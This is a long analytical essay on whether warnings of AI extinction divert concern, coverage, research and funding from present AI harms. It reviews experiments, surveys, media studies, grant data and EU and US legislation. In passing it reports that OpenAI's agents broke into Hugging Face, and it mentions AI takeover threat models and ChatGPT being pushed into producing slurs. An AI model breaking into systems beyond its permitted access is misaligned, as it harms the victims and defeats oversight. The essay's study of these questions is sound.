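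More specific measures have won support from a wide range of people. Bristow and colleagues mention open letters calling for the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and for a "safe harbor" that would protect independent evaluators from being sued or losing their accounts for looking for faults in an AI system. The safe harbor may be the best example of a shared remedy, because a researcher testing a system for racial bias needs the same protection as one testing whether it will help make biological weapons, and protecting one does not weaken protection for the other.

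Bristow and colleagues also suggest that governments give different concerns to different departments. Officials who deal with discrimination would then not have to argue every day with officials who deal with loss of control. The finance ministry would still have to divide the budget between the departments.

Experts assessed both concerns in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but listing risks together is easier than dividing money or staff between them. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could in principle look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. But Amodei proposed them as part of a plan to pace the development of the most advanced AI, so people worried about advanced AI will probably gain more from them unless someone widens their task.

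### Separating a risk from the politics around it

Businesses often have to manage very different risks at once. A chemical manufacturer must prevent spills this week and prepare for climate laws that could make its main product unprofitable in 20 years. Its managers estimate how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do. They can then accept the risk, reduce it, insure against it, or stop the activity that causes it.

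This method could make the argument about AI more productive. A critic of extinction warnings could accept that extinction is possible but argue that society should tolerate the risk for now, because the chance is small and other problems are urgent. An opponent could then dispute how small the chance is or what society would have to give up to reduce it, and neither would have to accuse the other of bad faith.

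Separating the assessment of a risk from the politics of talking about it would also help. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is an assessment, while Timnit Gebru's charge that executives use such warnings to avoid liability is about politics. Both could be right, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A legislator could therefore refuse to let AI companies write their own rules and still pay independent researchers to study loss of control.

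Some critics would reject this separation. They think choosing which risks to measure is a political act, because it gives power to the people who choose and takes attention from anyone whose problems are hard to count. That is a good reason to let more people take part in choosing, but it does not show that the measurements are wrong. However, nobody can reliably measure the chance of extinction from AI, so politics can more easily influence estimates of it.

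### How present systems could contribute to an existential catastrophe

Some researchers go further and argue that present harms could make extinction more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not threaten humanity's survival directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because the countries fighting it might develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.

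Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use may have similar effects. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear-armed countries. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. They think tension between countries deserves particular attention because it affects five of the six sources of risk in their diagram, though they call such conclusions highly uncertain.

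The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, no single harm comes close to destroying humanity. Fraud, manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption each weaken institutions a little, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

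A society can correct harms as they accumulate. Australia, for example, ended its Robodebt scheme, and a royal commission exposed what officials had done. The accumulative argument therefore holds only if harms build up faster than courts, journalists and voters can correct them. That could happen, particularly if the harms weaken the courts and newspapers, but a long list of harms is not enough to show it.

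One of the causal chains that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe concerns pandemics. It has roughly five steps.

1. Social media companies train programs to choose posts that keep users on their sites.
2. The programs favour posts that provoke strong emotions, including false posts about vaccines.
3. People who read those posts become less willing to accept vaccines, masks or quarantine.
4. A disease far deadlier than COVID-19 appears and spreads further because too few people cooperate.
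5. The disease kills everyone, or causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

There is good evidence for the first step, since the companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer. The effect on beliefs is harder to establish. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed posts in chronological order. After three months, the users' political polarisation had not measurably changed. The experiment was about politics rather than vaccines, and it could not show what would happen if feeds changed across a whole country, but it is a reason not to assume that the feeds change people's beliefs.

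The last step is the weakest. COVID-19 killed millions of people but did not come close to ending humanity, despite widespread false information. A disease that could kill everyone would have to be much worse, and many people who refused a COVID-19 vaccine might accept one if their neighbours were dying. A disease might also spread and kill so quickly that no amount of cooperation would be enough. False posts would determine whether humanity survived only in cases between these two, where the danger did not persuade enough people to cooperate but cooperation could still have worked. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

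A weak chain can still matter if it leads to a large risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century at 1 in 30. If false posts made that catastrophe a tenth more likely, they would add

1/30 × 1/10 = 1/300, or about 0.33 percentage points.

If the initial chance was 1 in 10,000, the same 10% increase would add only 1 in 100,000. The argument from risk factors therefore depends on an estimate of the initial chance, and many critics of extinction warnings distrust such estimates. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk. For example, AI that helped scientists design a vaccine sooner might save more people than false posts endangered.

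False posts about vaccines can lead to deaths in an ordinary epidemic, which is enough to justify acting against them. The chain of causes linking such posts to extinction matters more to people who put extinction first, because it gives them their own reason to care about social media. If the chain turned out to be weak, they would lose that reason, but the people harmed by false posts would still need help.

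### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, doubts that the two views can work together while one of them ranks problems by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, 2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy, and it accepts that work on accountability now and research on safety later could in theory inform each other.

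Loi and colleagues object mainly to arithmetic like Nick Bostrom's, in which future lives can outweigh any present harm. Someone who believes that people have a right not to suffer discrimination does not think a large enough benefit to others can cancel that right. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two views are at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other".

Loi and colleagues also object to treating AGI as inevitable. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. If people accept that AGI is coming, they discuss how to make it obey human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it and who should decide. This objection does not apply to everyone who fears extinction, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

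The objection about future lives also does not apply to every warning. Coxon and Hubinger fear the deaths of people alive now. Häggström accepts the argument about future generations but recommends using it less in public, because he thinks it can make the danger seem remote when the simpler point is that AI might kill us and the people we love within years.

However, leaving future generations out of the calculation would not fully answer AlgorithmWatch's objection. Hubinger's estimate is high enough that a simple calculation counting only people now alive would still rank extinction above most present harms. Someone who thinks rights should limit such calculations would object to this one too.

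Loi and colleagues offer their own causal chain, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and countries that cannot coordinate fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI, and suspect that people who rely on formal models overlook it because it is hard to calculate. They admit that this suspicion needs empirical research. Their comparison of plausibility needs it too, since they criticise others for speculative probabilities and give no better evidence for their own.

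AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights. It has also studied how language models handled regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation did not work properly for regional candidates. AlgorithmWatch wants strong protections for an uncertain future too, but its examples are mostly about systems already in use. This is sensible preparation if those systems are a good guide to later ones, but it will be incomplete if advanced AI fails in new ways.

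### What an alliance would leave unsettled

Häggström wants the two communities to unite against "accelerationists", people who think that excessive caution is the greater danger and that AI companies should be free to move quickly. He quotes Scott Alexander's December 2022 appeal, made soon after users got ChatGPT to produce racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander argued that the companies did not know how to control their AI, and that until they did, neither the people who wanted less racist AI nor those who feared extinction would get what they wanted.

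ChatGPT's failures are good evidence that the two concerns share a technical problem. But a safety researcher could consider that problem solved once systems reliably obey their owners, while an ethics researcher would still ask who controls them, because an obedient system can harm people on its owner's behalf.

Émile Torres, a critic of the safety community who has written with Gebru, expects the alliance between the two camps to break down. According to Häggström, Torres thinks many people who now want a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence once they believe it will be obedient. Torres objects to superintelligence itself, regarding it as a Western and colonial project. Häggström considers Torres and Gebru's attacks on the safety community unfair, but he concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety while racing ahead.

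The communities also disagree about facts and values. Häggström thinks a central question is whether the risk of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker has called it a "ghost story", and if she is right, money spent on preventing it should go elsewhere. Bristow and colleagues note that even if everyone agreed on the probability, safety researchers would tend to favour whatever protects the most people, including future ones, while ethics researchers would tend to favour those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two communities can still campaign together for a particular law, but they probably can't agree on a single list of priorities.

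Some of the remaining disagreements are easier to test. Bristow and colleagues recommend seeking evidence on disputed claims wherever possible, including the claim that the two communities compete for resources and attention.

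## Whether warnings of extinction lower people's concern about present harms

The distraction claim is much easier to test as a claim about individuals than in its other forms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the individual version in three experiments in 2024 and found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction make people less concerned about present harms.

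### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group.

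The participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up a problem's likelihood with its importance, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

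| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of the extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
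| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those would probably have seemed true by chance even if all were false.

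Only one of the seven figures for present harms is negative, whereas all seven should be if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. The negative figure, from the second study, is still too large to ignore. Participants who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value is just above the significance threshold. The third study had more participants and found a slight rise instead. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But all its participants were American, so it could not have detected an effect that was limited to the Britons in the second study.

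Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks, but none of their three rating questions asked how worried participants were. Participants thought present harms were more likely but rated the impact of the two about equally, and a person can think biased software is very common without caring much about it. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, but their article concentrates on the three ratings.

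### Five headlines and years of warnings

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas critics complain about years of talk about extinction. By February 2024, the participants had already been through the open letters and the Bletchley summit of 2023. If those had made people less concerned about present harms, they would have done so in all four groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

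Participants could also give every harm a high rating without having to decide which problem a government should deal with first. A sample of the public cannot show how editors, funders and legislators respond to the same warnings.

Hoes is more cautious than the title of her article. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating language models as if they were human, accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals. It leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms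 less visible.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", praised the experiments and said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason.

A live event may change beliefs more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if nobody impeded the development of advanced AI, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so other people might react differently. The main results concern only existential risk, so a similar survey with questions about present harms would usefully add to the Zurich experiments,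 as would an independent replication that included British participants.

### The finite pool of worry

Two theories from research on other subjects suggest that worrying about one danger reduces worry about another. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", meaning that their emotional resources are limited, so they worry less about one threat when they worry more about another. She first used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to support it, since people became more doubtful about climate change as the economy got worse.

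The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, compared the answers that 1,858 people in the United Kingdom gave in April 2019 with those they gave in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not measurably change on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the participants and their families, it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent of participants chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. For the United Kingdom, the two were almost tied.

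Large climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and might have raised concern about the climate while the pandemic lowered it. But hearing about these events did not correlate significantly with a change in how serious people thought climate change was.

People did pay less attention to the climate. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent during it.

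Weber helped test her own theory in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry, but suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention. Political scientists at Stony Brook University also found that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change, according to WSHU's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022).

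*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed and cites a finding that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts.

Worry about climate change is also an imperfect guide to worry about AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Fewer people have spent decades hearing about biased software, so concern about it may be easier to displace. But COVID-19 was killing people and keeping many others at home, so it should have displaced other worries far more easily than a prediction about a future machine could.

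### Zero-sum agenda setting

The other theory is about agenda setting, the process by which news coverage influences which issues people consider important. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that this process is zero-sum, so one issue gains only if another loses. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when researchers let them name as many as they liked. Governments have to divide a limited budget among issues.

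Zhu tested the theory on news reports and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, when many Americans were worried about the federal deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and a recession. News about either the deficit or the conflict reduced concern about the other but increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed the increase to reporters' frequent speculation about how the deficit or the conflict would affect the economy. News about the recession had no statistically clear effect on the other two concerns.

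Zhu still considered competition the normal case because four of the six relationships he measured went in the direction he had predicted, though those four included the two that were statistically unclear. Present harms from AI could resemble the recession in his study, since articles about extinction often mention job losses or misinformation too. Someone who reads such an article for its extinction warning might become more worried about work.

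The polls Zhu used also made competition between issues hard to avoid, because pollsters had asked people for the most important problem facing the country. Someone who switched their answer from the deficit to the war would count as a loss for the deficit, even if the deficit worried them as much as before. Peng and Zhu (2022) analysed Gallup polls with the same kind of question from 1958 to 2020 in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*. They too found that issues mainly competed, but issues involving material values were more likely to compete than those involving "postmaterialist" values, such as self-expression.

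### Level and share

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate a person's level of concern about present harms from its share of their total concern. Suppose a woman rates her concern about present harms at 8 out of 10 and about extinction at 4. After she reads a warning about extinction, the second rating rises to 6.

| | Present harms | Extinction | Present harms as a share of the total |
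|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 8 | 4 | 8/12 = 67% |
| After the warning | 8 | 6 | 8/14 = 57% |

If a warning of extinction makes a reader more concerned about extinction and no less concerned about present harms, present harms make up a smaller share of her total concern. People who deny that extinction warnings are a distraction usually rely on the level of concern about present harms rather than its share of the total, as Hoes and Gilardi do.

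Critics of the warnings usually argue that they reduce the share of discussion given to present harms. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies instead flood the discussion with possible future risks. If he is right, they could push present harms out of the discussion without making anyone less concerned about them.

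This kind of fall in share occurred in the third of the Zurich experiments. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.25 points on the five-point scale, and ratings for present harms by 0.12. Existential risks started from a lower rating, so they gained more in proportion, and present harms made up a smaller share of the total even though their own rating had risen slightly.

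A smaller share does damage only if the total being divided is fixed. Suppose a parliament holds 60 hours of hearings on AI and divides them in proportion to the woman's ratings. Present harms would get 40 hours before the warning and about 34 after it. But if the warning also persuaded the parliament to hold 70 hours, present harms would get 40 again.

The level of concern about a present harm matters more when people decide about one harm at a time. A voter asked whether to ban biased hiring software can support the ban however much she fears extinction.

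### Which messages move people to act

Some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe have concluded that they should talk less about extinction to the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure for regulation and that campaigners should start with more immediate harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

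They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

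A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

How far off a danger is does not fully explain this order. Messages about inequality and mental health, which are present concerns, also did poorly, while messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most popular theme in the test, might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

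A forced choice also measures how often people pick one message over another, not how persuasive each message is. A message about extinction could lose every comparison with one about jobs and still persuade people who saw it on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

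The public reaction of late 2026 only partly fits their argument. In November 2025 they saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing. By the following September, most Americans were concerned about human survival, and the fear had grown among liberals. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so this may support their view that people respond to concrete events. But it also suggests that extinction can become a widespread public concern once people can connect it with a real event.

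However, people who are concerned about AI do not always act on that concern politically. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected extinction made AI a political priority. The poll was taken before the hacking, so it would be useful to repeat it and to count how many people have since joined a campaign or written to a legislator.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over present harms will lead to audits, safety tests and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that governments might stop at smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Their plan assumes that concern about present harms can help efforts to prevent catastrophe, which is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

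### Complements and rivals

Two worries are complements if more of one tends to bring more of the other. A customer who hears that a restaurant has rats will probably trust its chicken less. Similarly, someone who reads that AI might kill everyone is unlikely to feel better about letting it judge job applications. The first Zurich study offers some support, since people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms.

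This argument is less persuasive to people who think the danger of extinction is imaginary. A campaigner against lead in tap water might not welcome a scare about another poison that she believes does not exist. The scare could make people worry more about their water for a while, but once it was over they might stop listening to her too.

Some people who fear extinction think that the claim "X distracts from Y" is often a dispute about the status of the groups that care about X and Y. Critics of AI companies seldom call biased software a distraction from the exploitation of data workers, or the reverse, even though the two issues could compete for the same researchers and hearing time. This is because the same people tend to campaign about both. Warnings of extinction come from different people. If the public accepts those warnings, Eliezer Yudkowsky will seem to have been right and Timnit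 Gebru wrong, and people may then trust him more and her less on other subjects, including bias.

This could explain why the argument continues despite the Zurich results, but the people who offer the explanation belong to one of the rival groups. Standing also matters in practice, because governments ask people they regard as authorities for advice. The unions and campaigners who objected to the Bletchley summit were complaining partly about who had been left out.

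Researchers could test the role of standing by giving two groups the same extinction warning, attributing it to an AI executive in one group and to a well-known critic of AI companies in the other. They could then ask both groups whose advice they would trust on biased hiring software. If the explanation is right, the executive's warning should make people more willing to trust AI executives on bias and less willing to trust critics of AI companies.

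## Whether the two concerns compete for news coverage, money and laws

A voter can fear both extinction and biased software, but an editor with one free page or a foundation with one grant left has to choose between them. If talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms, the effect should appear in what they publish, fund and enact.

### An early test

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who was closer to the safety community than to its critics, complained that both sides were arguing about whether concern over extinction distracts from present harms without looking at evidence. The researcher collected five kinds of evidence. Each was weak alone, but together they gave some reason to think that attention to extinction had not yet reduced the attention or money that present harms received, though much has changed since then.

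| Evidence | Late 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most capable models | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Google searches | Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the extinction warnings of that spring | Searches for "AI regulation" stayed low until August 2025, when a teenager's suicide made news |
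| Twitter followers | Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster than before | Many academics left the site, so newer counts would be hard to compare |
| Grants | Two foundations gave larger grants to groups that work on present harms | Ten foundations started a $500 million programme in 2025 |
| Environmentalism | Richer countries had reduced air pollution while also worrying about the climate | Pollution and electricity bills from data centres became election issues |

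Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it told federal agencies to guard against discrimination. It was good evidence that one policy could serve both concerns. Trump ended both provisions when he revoked the order, and this had nothing to do with one concern distracting from the other.

The researcher also estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, since one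 popular article could mention both subjects. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about danger, such as "risk" or "harm", rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after the release of ChatGPT. Explicit warnings became up to three times as common. But journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones they meant, so it is unclear which concern the increase reflects.

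For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms described in 16,312 of them. Risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, and legal risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Only 7.2 per cent mentioned existential risk.

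Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about present harms, coverage of present harms would have lost about one article in 14. The real loss was probably smaller, because many articles mentioned more than one kind of harm. However, a count gives a long front-page interview about extinction the same weight as a passing remark about privacy. Allaham and colleagues could also get the full text of only about a quarter of the articles they found, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages.

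A bigger problem is that the figure combines nearly three years of coverage, so it can't show whether articles about discrimination became rarer in spring 2023, when the extinction warnings were at their height. Monthly counts of both subjects would be a much better test, particularly if researchers compared newspapers that covered the warnings heavily with those that mostly ignored them.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) offers the closest comparison, between American outlets of different political leanings. When covering the failures of AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems. Jobs, inequality and the environment appeared in 25.7 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles on AI harms, compared with 36.7 per cent of left-wing outlets' articles.

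It seems more likely that editors chose the harms that suited their readers' politics than that coverage of extinction crowded out this other coverage. Right-wing outlets covered discrimination and offensive content more than left-wing ones did (36.1 against 24.9 per cent). The examples Allaham and colleagues give from right-wing outlets include complaints that ChatGPT might give answers skewed against conservatives and that Gemini, another chatbot, had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour.

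Local events may also matter more than warnings. Allaham and colleagues found that only 1.9 per cent of articles in the 27-country sample mentioned environmental risks, the smallest share of any category they reported. Two years later, data centres were on the ballot in ten American states.

### Research papers

Conferences publish a limited number of papers, though the limit has risen quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract.

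| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Ethics papers as a share of ethics and safety papers combined | 90% | 49% |

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and the last row supports that. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers rose slightly. As far as these figures can show, ethics research was no harder to publish in 2025 than in 2020, but ethics was no longer the larger of the two fields. At the machine learning and language conferences, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025, against 6.4 per cent for safety, so any competition for space may have been stronger there.

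Much of the growth in safety research also had little obvious connection with extinction. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Companies need some of that work to sell a reliable chatbot. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Some researchers study how models work internally because they fear extinction, so 28 is too low a count of the papers written for that reason.

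Silva is mainly concerned with who is missing from this work. No safety paper named Black communities, and only eight mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly a result of the study's definitions, which usually place research on social bias under ethics. But some of the papers on race found that safety measures did harm. For example, filters meant to remove abusive language can wrongly flag African American English. In such cases, a method from one field causes a problem that researchers in the other have to discover. This is a stronger reason for researchers in the two fields to talk to each other than a general appeal for unity.

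Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own community, and that the links between the two communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so the dependence on them is weak evidence about the division between safety and ethics.

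Another of their measures is better evidence of separation. A chain of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. The communities are therefore further apart than chance would make them, though not enormously. Roytburg and Miller did not study citations, which they considered a noisier measure, so researchers may read each other's work more than they collaborate. Separation also does not prove competition, since groups such as dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together but do not compete for patients.

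### Grants and public money

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Two organisations are a small sample, and the increases could reflect decisions made before the warnings, since foundations may take months to decide on a grant.

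The larger commitments follow the same pattern. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its effects on rights and workers. In October 2025 another group of ten, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI, which covers democracy, education and work, among other subjects. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

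These sums are not directly comparable, since the first two cover several years and many subjects and the last was one round of grants. They do show that the two kinds of work get most of their money from different donors. A foundation that has supported civil rights for decades is unlikely to move its money to research on superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy's donors were unlikely to spend theirs on work about facial recognition. This limits competition for private money, although a donor new to both fields would still have to choose between them.

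Competition for public money is more plausible, because a government spends from a single budget. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and its research funding agency put £31 million into a programme on responsible AI. The government also pays for regulators, tribunals and courts that deal with discrimination, including discrimination by software. Comparing the two programmes alone would therefore exaggerate the difference in spending, but nobody has worked out how much of those bodies' budgets goes to AI.

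GAAIA, a federal bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, could give the American equivalent of the British institute $100 million a year. It would also require independent audits of the leading developers for catastrophic risks and fund efforts to understand how AI affects jobs. The 269-page bill covers both concerns, but as the article's title implies, it may never pass.

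Somewhat unexpectedly, supporters of stricter AI rules appear to have outspent their rivals in the 2026 elections. Public First, a network that supports such rules and receives much of its money from Anthropic and others worried about advanced AI, says it spent more than $63 million. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) gives lower figures, $44.4 million for Public First's camp and $27.9 million for Leading the Future's.

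The network helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on the most advanced models. It also helped elect Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was meant to prevent discrimination by programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In his case, money from people who fear advanced AI helped a politician known for his work on a harm from AI already in use.

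### Laws in Europe and America

The European Union offers the best apparent example of crowding out in law. Its AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including ranking job applicants and assessing borrowers, which are among the main concerns of the AI ethics community. Companies were supposed to comply with the rules for these uses from August 2026, but an amendment gave them until December 2027, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a product already subject to safety rules, such as a lift. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began in August 2026, as planned. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to assess very large risks, including loss of control.

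When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. A year earlier Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in an influential report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a delay only for high-risk systems, perhaps because those rules affect ordinary employers and banks throughout Europe, while the rules for general-purpose models mostly affect a few foreign developers. A critic could reasonably say that the effect was to protect people from a hypothetical machine while job applicants had to wait for protection.

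Other parts of the act also suggest that concern about competitiveness explains the delay to the high-risk duties better than fear of AGI does. The act's first bans, which applied from February 2025, included social scoring and most uses of AI to read workers' emotions. Its rules on general-purpose models require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is close to what Gebru and her co-authors demanded in 2023. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, which legislators would have had little reason to do if they had lost interest in present harms.

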